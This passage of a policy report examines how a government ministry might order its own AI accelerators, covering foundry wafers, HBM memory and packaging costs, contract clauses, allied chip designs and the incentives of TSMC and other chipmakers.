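1. The workload. The ministry decides which models it wants to run, for how many users and at what speed. The allied accelerators on sale today are for inference, so a ministry that wants to train large models should probably stop here and buy GPUs. Otherwise its own models become the acceptance test, and it should write that test before it talks to any designer.

2. Design rights. The ministry needs permission to manufacture the chip and to go on manufacturing it if the designer fails or changes owner. A third party should hold a copy of the design files for that case. Most chips also contain circuit blocks that the designer has licensed from others, such as Arm's processor cores, and those licences may not extend to a new customer.

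3. The process. A layout for one foundry's process does not work at another, and moving it can take more than a year. A 3-nanometre wafer cost about $20,000 in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025). Reports on 2 nanometres disagree: Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a wafer above $30,000, while TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) implies $22,000 to $24,000. Rapidus hopes to offer 2 nanometres in volume in the second half of 2027. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, found that it had a working prototype but no committed volume customer, so a government could probably get capacity there but would be among the first to find the faults.

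4. The test chip. Foundries let several customers share a wafer, and the cost of the masks, to try out small pieces of a design. The riskiest pieces are usually the connections to the memory and between the dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer). A test chip adds months to the schedule, but an error found at this stage costs far less than one in the full chip.

5. The masks. At "tape-out" the designer releases the finished layout, and the foundry makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A set costs tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres, and any later change to the design means replacing some or all of it.

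6. The first wafers. When these leave the plant, engineers switch on the chips and look for faults. A serious fault means new masks and another trip through the plant. FuriosaAI showed its RNGD chip in public in August 2024 and received the first production cards 17 months later. It spent part of that time stabilising the hardware and improving the software.

7. Volume production. TSMC allocates capacity well ahead, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate the allocation. Customers who want more than their share may pay a premium that raises some costs by as much as 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

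8. HBM. Although memory joins the chip late, the buyer has to order it early. The three suppliers set prices by the year, and TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) describes talks on 2027 supply already under way in the second quarter of 2026. On the same calendar, a buyer that needs memory in 2028 should start negotiating by spring 2027. Meanwhile long-term agreements are tying up more and more memory capacity, as Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reports.

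9. Advanced packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Alternatives exist: Samsung packages the Rebellions chip itself, and Amazon plans to use Intel's EMIB technology for some of its accelerators in 2027. The designer has to choose early, because the package affects the layout. Testing needs a reservation too, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the generation before.

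10. Servers and software. Someone has to build machines around the chip. The French designer SiPearl had its first processor running in July and still had to persuade Taiwanese manufacturers to build servers for it, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *SiPearl turns to Taiwan ODMs to bring Rhea-based servers to market*. Software work has to begin alongside the first step, because a ministry cannot run its acceptance test without it.

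The steps after design take a long time even when they go well. Axelera has finished designing its Titania chip and plans volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI čip bez drahých pamětí a vodního chlazení* puts wider availability and the first customer installations in early 2028, more than a year after the company presented the design.

### An order for 100,000 accelerators

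The earlier estimate for an order of this size left out defects and prices. Suppose each accelerator has two dies of 800 square millimetres and eight stacks of HBM. The usual formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or 64 whole dies. If 70% of them work, each wafer yields about 45 good dies. The order needs 200,000 dies, so it needs about 4,400 wafers, along with 800,000 stacks of HBM.

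The number of packaging wafers depends on the size of the finished package. Two dies, eight memory stacks and the gaps between them might take up 2,800 square millimetres, and the same formula then gives about 12 packages per CoWoS wafer. At prices for late 2026 and 2027, the main parts cost about $1.25 billion, or $12,500 per accelerator:

| Part | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
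| 3-nanometre wafers | 4,400 | $25,000 | $110 million |
| HBM4 stacks, 36 gigabytes each | 800,000 | $1,300 | $1.04 billion |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 8,300 | $12,000 | $100 million |

The wafer price starts from TrendForce's figure of $20,000 and adds the 10% rise expected for 2026, then the further 15% rise that TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported for the second half of the year. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) puts a CoWoS wafer at about $10,000, and TSMC is reportedly considering raising that price by up to 20%.

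The memory price comes from *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), which relays a Korean newspaper's forecast that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack will rise from $600 to $1,300. This is consistent with *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (The Tribune, 2026), which reports that Samsung is asking for $4 to $5 per gigabit. At $4.50 per gigabit, a 36-gigabyte (288-gigabit) stack costs $1,296. These are forecasts and asking prices, and suppliers rarely disclose what customers finally pay.

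A government would probably pay more for HBM4 than the big customers do. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports SK Hynix prices that the investment bank Cantor picked up at a trade fair in August, which were $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. For 800,000 stacks, the gap between Nvidia's price and AMD's is $230 million, about twice the wafer bill. A first-time buyer with a single order should budget for at least AMD's price.

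The next table shows results for different yields and order sizes. Its last column adds $500 million for the design, spread over all the accelerators.

| Order and yield | Chip wafers | HBM stacks | Main parts, per accelerator | With design cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 50% | 6,250 | 800,000 | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| 100,000 at 70% | 4,400 | 800,000 | $12,500 | $17,500 |
| 100,000 at 90% | 3,500 | 800,000 | $12,300 | $17,300 |
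| 10,000 at 70% | 440 | 80,000 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| 500,000 at 70% | 22,200 | 4,000,000 | $12,500 | $13,500 |

Chip yield has little effect on the cost, because the silicon is cheap compared with the memory. Packaging yield matters more, since a failed package can ruin eight good stacks of HBM. If 5% of packages fail, the government has to buy another 42,000 stacks for about $55 million, more than twice what it would save by raising chip yield from 70% to 90%.

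The order needs only a small share of world output of each of the three inputs. Even allowing for defects, it would use under 3% of TSMC's monthly 3-nanometre wafer capacity and nearly 8% of a month's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end cloud accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, so the whole order is about 0.4% of that year's expected shipments. But the order's small size is little help if other customers have already reserved all the supply.

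Memory would probably run short first. TSMC appears willing to sell extra wafers at a premium. It also aims to more than double its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2027, and other companies are taking on some of the packaging. But Cantor heard that customers had already bought all of the 2027 HBM supply, and that Nvidia was choosing shorter memory stacks for a coming product because it could not get enough of the taller ones. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) partly contradicts this, reporting that talks on 2027 supply were still unresolved in mid-August. Even so, those talks are with the largest customers, and a new customer could not expect much of what remains.

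HBM3E, an older type of memory, costs about $1.50 per gigabit and would cut the memory bill to some $350 million if the price held and a supplier had any to spare. Axelera's Titania uses LPDDR6, a relative of the memory in phones, instead of HBM, so it doesn't need CoWoS either. Axelera AI (2026) describes LPDDR6 as low-cost and readily available. Titania's memory is slower, however, delivering about 2.5 terabytes per second, roughly half as much as the Rebellions chip. That may still be a good trade for a government without a memory contract.

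Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a Blackwell accelerator would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. At $35,000, a government chip that performed equally well would recover its $500 million design cost after about 22,000 units. If it did only half the work of a Blackwell, the comparable price would be $17,500, and the government would need the whole order of 100,000 to break even. A public chip that is mediocre or made in small numbers is therefore a very expensive way to buy computing power, even before counting servers and software.

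Of the three risks, a direct order mainly reduces the risk of a long wait, and only partly. The government no longer waits behind Nvidia's other customers, but it must queue separately for wafers, memory and packaging, and the slowest of these determines the delivery date. A direct order does not help if an export licence is refused. It protects against a blockade of Taiwan only if the chip, its packaging and its servers all come from somewhere else, such as Samsung's plants in South Korea.

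### What the contracts should settle

The government, or a company acting for it, will usually need separate agreements for wafers, memory and packaging. Most of the risk comes from problems that none of these agreements covers. A design-service company can take responsibility for many of those problems by selling finished, tested accelerators under one contract, and its margin is probably worth paying for a first order.

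A contract for reserved capacity should specify the number of wafers per month, the process, the dates and the plant. The plant matters because 3-nanometre wafers "from TSMC" will normally be made in Taiwan. The government should also ask for the right to use the capacity for a different chip or pass it to another customer, in case its own design is late.

When capacity is scarce, suppliers often want payment in advance. Many governments' budget rules restrict payment before delivery, so the finance ministry needs to be involved before negotiations start. A bank guarantee can secure the refund if the supplier fails, and paying in stages as the work progresses limits how much money is at risk at once.

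A take-or-pay contract commits the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. In 2012, AMD needed far fewer wafers than it had promised to buy from the foundry GlobalFoundries, and agreed to pay $320 million to get out of the commitment. In the 100,000-accelerator order, cancelling half the wafers under such a clause would cost $55 million, while cancelling half the memory would cost $520 million. The memory contract is therefore the one to negotiate hardest, for a lower minimum or a right to resell.

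Penalties for late delivery protect the buyer very little. A penalty of 0.5% per week on the wafer contract comes to $550,000 a week. If the memory has already arrived and the government borrows at 4%, the interest on the memory alone is about $800,000 a week. Foundries seldom accept large penalties, especially when other customers want the same capacity. Monthly production reports and the right to send engineers to the plant would help more, because they give the buyer time to react.

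The clause on licence refusal has to cover refusals at different stages of production. If the refusal comes before production starts, the government should get its prepayment back. If wafers are already in the plant, the government should pay for finished work and be able to cancel the rest. If the accelerators are complete but cannot be shipped, the supplier should store them for an agreed period, perhaps a year, while the designer seeks a licence. Ordinary force majeure clauses are not enough because they typically excuse the supplier from delivering without specifying who gets the money.

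The memory and packaging contracts need matching clauses. Otherwise, a refused licence at the foundry could leave the government owing a billion dollars for HBM with no chips to attach it to. The government should also accept part of the risk. If the designer loses its status because somebody missed an application deadline, for example, the foundry will reasonably expect to be paid.

### What allied designs have delivered

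By late 2026 allied designers had working chips to sell, but in small numbers. The table gives peak speed at 8-bit precision in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, reaches about 4.5.

| Chip | Foundry and process | Position in late 2026 | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel100 (Rebellions, South Korea) | Samsung, 4 nm | Shipments planned for the second half of 2026 | 2.0 |
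| RNGD (FuriosaAI, South Korea) | TSMC, 5 nm | In volume production since January | 0.5 |
| Titania (Axelera, Netherlands) | TSMC, 4 nm | Volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 | 2.5 |
| Monaka (Fujitsu, Japan) | TSMC, 2 nm and 5 nm | First deliveries from April 2027 | 0.07 |
| Rhea1 (SiPearl, France) | TSMC, 6 nm | First chips delivered by September | General-purpose processor |

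FuriosaAI has the clearest production record. ZDNet Korea's *퓨리오사AI, 2세대 칩 '레니게이드' 양산 개시* (2026) reports a first batch of 4,000 RNGD cards in January and a plan for about 20,000 over the year. In October the company still expected to ship 20,000 in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. The combined rated peak speed of 20,000 RNGD cards is about that of 2,300 Nvidia B200s, so the whole year's output could not replace the 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in the German ministry example.

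In one test, four RNGD cards produced 60 tokens (pieces of words) per second from a 32-billion-parameter LG model, according to *퓨리오사AI, NPU ‘RNGD’ 양산 돌입··· ‘한국 넘어 세계시장 향한다’* (2026). In another demonstration, with OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b model, RNGD took 5.8 milliseconds per token. Both speeds are comfortable for a person reading along. But the LG test served one request at a time, and a data centre makes its money back by serving many at once. FuriosaAI recommends using the chip alongside GPUs, which would still do the training.

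The Rebel100 comes closer to Nvidia's chips. It joins four dies with 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, and its peak speed is in line with that of Nvidia's H200, while it draws 600 watts instead of 700, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rebellions details industry's first quad-chiplet AI solution with UCIe interconnects* (2026). In Rebellions' own tests, the chip matched the H200's speed with up to 1.7 times the energy efficiency, ZDNet Korea's *리벨리온, 차세대 AI칩 '리벨 100'으로 명칭 변경...왜?* (2026) reports, though independent tests would be more convincing. Rebellions has roughly caught up with the H200, but Nvidia has already replaced that chip with its Blackwell generation.

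Axelera's smaller Europa chip began shipping in September. *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip* (Vels, 2026) gives its speed as 629 trillion operations per second. The company says over 600 customers use its products, though its first chips went into devices such as factory cameras, not data centres. Titania would be its first serious data-centre product. Axelera promises up to seven times the work per watt of competing servers, but that figure comes from its own simulations.

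Monaka and Rhea1 are central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a server, and neither can replace a large accelerator. Fujitsu presents Monaka as a way to run AI models without a GPU, but ETN's *Fujitsu haastaa GPU-palvelimet ilmajäähdytetyllä AI-suorittimella* notes that the company does not compare it directly with the most powerful GPUs. The estimate of 69.7 trillion operations per second in Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu's Monaka CPU stacks its entire cache on a separate 5nm die* (2026) is under 2% of a B200's. Monaka's design also shows a useful way to limit cost, because Fujitsu uses 2-nanometre silicon for less than 30% of the total die area and makes the rest on a cheaper process.

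SiPearl's experience shows the risk of delay. Its Rhea1 chip was several years late when the first units went to Bull, the French company fitting them into JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany. Performance figures were still to come, according to ETN's *Eurooppa sai oman supertietokoneprosessorin*. In the meantime, JUPITER has been running its AI work on Nvidia accelerators, a sensible safeguard against delays to a publicly backed chip. SiPearl has brought in two design partners, Alcor Micro and Egis, for the successor, Rhea2. Complete packages are expected from mid-2028, according to Hardwareluxx's *SiPearl Rhea2*.

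### Software is part of the price

Developers have written AI software for Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007. A new accelerator needs its own compiler, which translates models into instructions for the chip, and its own tools for finding errors and dividing work across thousands of machines.

Open-source software has made it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to others. Marshall Choy of Rebellions says that anyone who has worked with PyTorch, a common framework for building models, or vLLM, a program for serving them, already knows how to use his company's platform. He may well be right for popular models. But a research group that has written its own code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would have to rewrite it, and new kinds of models usually run on Nvidia hardware first.

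Suppose the government needs 200 engineers for five years to adapt and maintain its software, at $250,000 each per year. That is $250 million, or $2,500 for each of the 100,000 accelerators. In the earlier calculation, a chip half as good as a Blackwell only just broke even, so this cost alone would put it at a loss.

Lost performance can cost even more than staff. IlSoftware.it's *Si chiama Europa il chip AI europeo* (2026) points out that memory, numerical precision and the compiler can greatly change a chip's real performance, whatever its theoretical speed. If immature software gets a quarter less work out of each chip, the government needs 133,000 accelerators to do the work of 100,000. The extra accelerators cost over $400 million, plus the servers and electricity to run them.

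A ministry can control some of this through the contract. It should ask for access to the compiler's source code and a deadline for supporting important new models. It should also keep some GPUs for work the new chip cannot do. An existing chip with paying customers has an advantage because others have already found many of its faults.

### Early signs that an order is failing

Chip projects seldom collapse in one day. The trouble usually shows up in smaller ways, and a ministry that knows where to look can stop before it has spent most of the money:

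- The designer is ready to order masks but has no memory contract. The chips may then arrive on time and sit in a warehouse.

- Performance figures still come from simulation when working chips exist. Simulation is normal for Titania, which has yet to enter production. Several months after the first chips, it would suggest that the measured results are disappointing.

- A supplier changes its business. Codasip, a Czech company, was to lead the server processor in the DARE project, with up to €35.3 million in promised subsidies. It has since sold part of the company to the American chipmaker Onsemi and moved its focus towards secure chips for uses such as defence. e15's *Evropa má vlastní AI čip, který chce konkurovat Nvidii* says it is unclear when the processor will arrive.

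- Announced demand is much larger than signed demand. In September Axelera's chief executive spoke of signed deals worth "tens of millions" and possible business of about $1.5 billion. In November the company claimed over $300 million in confirmed commitments for Titania. All three statements can be true, but a ministry should ask how much customers have actually paid.

- Public buyers choose something else. Bull, which is installing Rhea1 in Germany, is also building the €387.8 million LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland with processors and accelerators from AMD. There are good reasons for that choice, but a designer that cannot win orders from its own governments will struggle to pay for the next chip.

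- Only the designer's engineers can get the models to run. If the ministry's own staff can't repeat a demonstration within a few weeks, the software is not ready for volume production.

The best time to act on these signs is after the first wafers and before volume production. By then the government may have spent its $500 million on the design, but most of the $1.25 billion for parts should still be unspent. The memory contract makes it harder to act then, because the government has to sign it early to get any HBM. A right to cancel or resell the memory if the first chips fail would be expensive, but without it the government could finish a bad chip just because it has already paid for the memory.

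## What a foundry gains and risks by serving governments

Every cancellation right in a ministry's contract shifts some risk to the supplier. A foundry with idle machines might accept that risk to win the work. TSMC has no spare capacity on its newest lines, so it will weigh a government's order against what Nvidia or Apple would offer for the same wafers.

### Full fabs and empty ones

A foundry spends most of its money before it sells a single wafer. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion, which the company writes off over five years. It can process 30,000 wafers a month, each of which sells for $25,000 and costs $5,000 in materials, power and other running expenses. The annual result depends mostly on how full the plant is:

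| Capacity in use | Revenue | Running costs | Write-off | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 70% | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 50% | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.0 billion | –$0.4 billion |

This plant breaks even at about 56% of capacity. After five years it is fully written off, and if it still runs at capacity and charges the same price, it earns $7.2 billion a year. A foundry therefore prefers a customer who will fill its lines for ten years to one who pays slightly more for a few months. The order for 100,000 accelerators would take 4,400 wafers, or 1.2% of the plant's annual capacity.

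TSMC's plants are running close to full capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned revenue of $46.72 billion, with a gross margin (what remains after production costs) of 66.4%. But a new process is expensive to start up even when every wafer has a buyer. The margin had slipped from 67.7%, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to rising shipments of 2-nanometre chips.

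TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, a little over a third of its expected revenue. Before it announced that range in July, analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports spending of $40.64 billion in the first nine months, so TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last three to reach the bottom of its range.

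New plants take years to add supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a process and its products, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. In October he announced an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That is relatively quick because the process already exists.

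Chipmakers also remember losing money after their last building rush. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts how carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then found that other customers had taken the capacity they had given up. Buyers began ordering the same chips twice to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers built for this inflated demand before it vanished. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips was growing rapidly.

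Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and TSMC now discounts its customers' forecasts. He explained in July that each customer gives an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. TSMC therefore checks the progress of customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports that it also looks at customers' finances and has sent a team to the United States to examine the power supply.

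Even after these checks, demand exceeds what TSMC can make. In April, Wei said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, 박 reports, the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. Because the forecast worsened so quickly, a ministry has reason to doubt that the queue will clear on its own.

### Who got the wafers in 2026

Around the start of 2026, TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its most important customers. Analysts cut their 2026 forecast for Google's own AI chips from four million to three million, reportedly because CoWoS packaging was scarce. All three companies could easily have paid for more capacity.

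CNAS reports that TSMC reserved capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even when they paid less. This makes sense for a company that fears an AI slump, since people will probably keep buying phones even then. But it means a foundry may turn away a higher bid from a buyer it trusts less.

Early commitment also mattered. By spring, customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they had reserved all the capacity of a planned fourth plant in Arizona before construction began. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, but customers have already booked much of the increase.

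Foundry capacity came free in March 2026, when uncertainty over licences held up Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Nvidia moved that capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. Because Nvidia had booked the capacity, it chose the new use, and a government with its own chip design had no chance to bid. A government with a firm order for Vera Rubin might have gained a little from the switch.

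### A ministry's order beside Nvidia's

Most of TSMC's revenue comes from American companies. According to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), customers in North America provided 74% of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 4% from Japan and 4% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. In 2024 one customer, almost certainly Apple, accounted for 22% of sales and another, probably Nvidia, for 12%. Nvidia's share has very likely grown since, because high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, reached 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

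The 100,000-accelerator order would bring TSMC about $210 million for wafers and packaging, or roughly ten hours of its current revenue. TSMC served 534 customers in 2025 and took an average of $229 million from each. The largest customers raise that average far above what most spend, so a government order of this size would be larger than most customers' yearly business. Unlike other customers, the ministry wants to place a single order, and it wants the scarcest processes.

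| | Nvidia | Apple | Large cloud company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Among the largest buyers | Among the largest buyers | Large, often through a designer such as Broadcom | 4,400 wafers |
| Repeat business | New products about every year | New phone chips every year | New chips every year or two | Perhaps nothing for five years |
| Price | Can pay almost any likely increase | Lower prices for reliable demand | Can pay a premium | Would probably have to pay a premium |
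| Prepayment | Has prepaid suppliers for capacity | Its record lessens the need | Has the cash | Often needs special budget approval |
| Engineering effort | Spread over huge volumes | Often first on a new process | Partly handled by the designer | Much the same work for few wafers |

Small orders can cost a foundry more in engineering time relative to their value. Suppose a new chip takes 100 of the foundry's engineers one year, at $200,000 each. That $20 million is 18% of a $110 million wafer order but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. Engineers who know a new process well are also hard to hire, so a $20 million payment would not fully compensate the foundry for taking them off Apple's next chip. A ministry can reduce the work for the foundry's engineers by hiring a design-service company that has already used the process.

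Governments can offer a foundry some things that cloud companies cannot. Governments rarely go bankrupt, and their hospitals and weather services need computing power whether or not investors are excited about AI. They can also help with electricity connections, building permits and visas. A foundry building plants in several countries may value that help more than a price a few per cent higher per wafer.

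### What a cancelled order costs

Suppose a foundry spends $1 billion on capacity for a government. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the government will cancel, and it expects to recover 60% of the money by selling the capacity to someone else. Its expected loss is the chance of cancellation multiplied by the part it cannot recover:

0.25 × (1 – 0.60) × $1 billion = $100 million

For a customer with a 5% chance of cancelling and 90% recovery, the same calculation gives an expected loss of $5 million. If both customers pay the same price, the foundry is on average $95 million better off with the second.

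The government can remove the foundry's expected loss from a cancellation by paying a non-refundable deposit of $400 million, which equals what the foundry cannot recover and counts towards the price if the order goes ahead. A deposit of $200 million halves the expected loss. A take-or-pay clause has the same effect as the full deposit if it makes the government pay whatever resale does not cover, but the foundry has to believe that the government will pay. If a parliament must approve the money each year and the foundry sees a one-in-ten chance that it will refuse after a cancellation, an expected loss of $10 million remains.

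The government could also pay a higher price. The foundry would collect it only in the 75% of cases where the order goes ahead, so it would need an extra $133 million rather than $100 million. A deposit is therefore cheaper for a government that is confident it will not cancel, apart from the cost of borrowing the money early.

A ministry will reasonably want its deposit back if Washington blocks the shipment by refusing an export licence. If 5 of the 25 percentage points come from that risk, a refundable deposit leaves the foundry with an expected loss of 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. The foundry will probably try to add that amount to the price.

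The 60% figure is the weak part of the calculation. With Nvidia asking for more wafers than it can get, TSMC could resell most cancelled capacity within weeks, although finished wafers of a government's own design would be nearly worthless to anyone else. In a slump, TSMC might recover very little. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a customer is likely to cancel when demand is high or during a slump.

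A foundry can expect to lose less on a government order than on a cloud company's, even if the government is more likely to cancel, because the cloud company tends to cancel when the foundry can recover the least. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI slump, and that after a cancellation the foundry recovers 20% of its money in a slump and 95% otherwise. A government has a 25% chance of cancelling in either case, because elections and budget fights do not follow the chip market. A cloud company cancels only in a slump, and then half the time, so its overall chance of cancelling is 10%. The foundry's expected loss on $1 billion is then $50 million with the government and $80 million with the cloud company.

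These probabilities are invented, and a real slump would squeeze public budgets too, but most of TSMC's large AI customers could still slow down in the same year. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A finance ministry should make this argument when a foundry asks for a large deposit, and show that its computing centre has funding for several years.

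When an analyst asked in July about TSMC's growing dependence on its top five customers, Wei replied that this was not a concern and that many new companies were entering the AI business. He may be right, but if TSMC is not worried about relying on a few customers, it will not give up much to win a ministry as another.

### Fines, Washington and host governments

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a chip that TSMC had made. Huawei had been under American restrictions for years, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. The chip apparently came through Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered it from TSMC in its own name. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the US authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

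Press reports in April 2025 said the American inquiry could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Settlements can be far smaller. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over its sale of about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei.

Whether or not TSMC ever pays such a sum, the threat changes how a foundry judges a small order. At TSMC's third-quarter operating margin of 58.7%, the government's $210 million would yield about $123 million in operating profit. A $1 billion fine would wipe out the profit from eight such orders. A foundry will therefore want to know exactly who designed the chip and who will use it.

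A ministry should find these checks easier to pass than a start-up, because it has a public address, a known purpose and no hidden parent company. The foundry is more likely to have doubts about the designer the ministry hires, especially if the designer has other customers or has recently changed owners. A government that brings the designer's ownership records and BIS paperwork to the first meeting saves the foundry much work.

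If Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying an ally, the company would almost certainly obey, because it needs American machines and gets about three-quarters of its revenue from American customers. It dropped Huawei even though Huawei accounted for around 14% of its sales in 2019. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* concludes that TSMC avoided financial damage because demand far exceeded supply. Given today's shortage, it could drop a European ministry with no visible effect on its results.

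Host governments also put pressure on foundries. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, and in July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the latest $100 billion was to support demand from leading US customers. A new plant outside Taiwan may therefore have no room for an allied buyer, and proposals in Washington to serve American buyers first would make access harder still. Taiwan also wants to keep the best technology at home, and has at times required TSMC's foreign plants to stay a generation or two behind.

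TSMC expects plants abroad to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). On this year's expected revenue of about $176 billion, a drop of 3 to 4 points would reduce gross profit by $5 billion to $7 billion a year. TSMC is giving up that money for access to customers and good relations with governments, mainly the American one. It evidently responds to political pressure, but that pressure comes from governments that can offer or threaten far more than a single chip order.

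### Foundries with more room for a new customer

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all have stronger reasons than TSMC to take on a government.

| Foundry | Need for new customers | Main attraction | Main drawback | Advanced plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Low | Best record with accelerators | Full lines | Mostly Taiwan, also Arizona |
| Samsung | Moderate | Also makes HBM and does packaging | Small market share, and its 4-nanometre line is full | South Korea, also Texas |
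| Intel | High | Packaging that rivals CoWoS | Short record of making chips for others | United States, also Ireland |
| Rapidus | Very high | Would value an early customer | No volume production yet | Japan |

Samsung is probably the best match for an allied government at present. It is the only company that can supply the wafers, the HBM and the packaging, and memory is the part a government is most likely to lack. A ministry could offer to fill part of a Samsung production line if the company also reserves memory for the government. But Samsung's memory business is now so profitable that its managers may see little reason to sell scarce HBM to help the foundry.

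Intel badly needs outside customers. Its foundry business lost more than $13 billion in 2024, and in July 2025 the company warned that it might drop its planned 14A process if it could not find a major customer. Its prospects seem to have improved since. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that several American companies were talking to TSMC's rivals, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed Intel's packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. But the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so a buyer that wants to rely less on the US government would be choosing a supplier that government partly owns.

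A government order could help Rapidus considerably. If its plant starts at 5,000 wafers a month, an order for 4,400 would take up almost a month of output, and a successful accelerator would help persuade other customers. Rapidus would also be the ministry's biggest gamble of the four.

Low yields need not deter a government, because silicon is a small part of an accelerator's cost. A fall in yield from 70% to 40% would add only about $840 per accelerator, and the government could ask a struggling foundry to charge per good die instead of per wafer. A foundry that delivers half the chips a year late would be harder to accept.

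A ministry also cannot hold an auction among the four foundries. Wei, borrowing a customer's phrase, told analysts that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". Because a chip layout fits only one foundry's process, a ministry has to choose long before it knows which foundry will have capacity. None of the four protects a buyer from a refused export licence.

### Memory makers have less need of governments

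The three HBM makers are in an even stronger position than TSMC. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030, and Micron's chief executive foresees no end to it. Both have an interest in predicting a long shortage while they negotiate prices, but rising prices support their forecasts.

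Memory companies can also use their capacity for other products. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The 100,000-accelerator order needs 28.8 million gigabytes of HBM, so it would displace 86 million to 115 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for at least five million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Laptop and phone makers are also short of memory, so a supplier gives up a lot of good business to serve the ministry.

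Memory companies worry less about cancellation during a shortage because they can often sell standard HBM stacks to another accelerator maker, unlike a government's processor, which nobody else can use. If a memory company could recover 90% of a cancelled $1 billion order, its expected loss would be $25 million, compared with $100 million in the earlier example. In a glut it might recover only 30%, which would raise the expected loss to $175 million.

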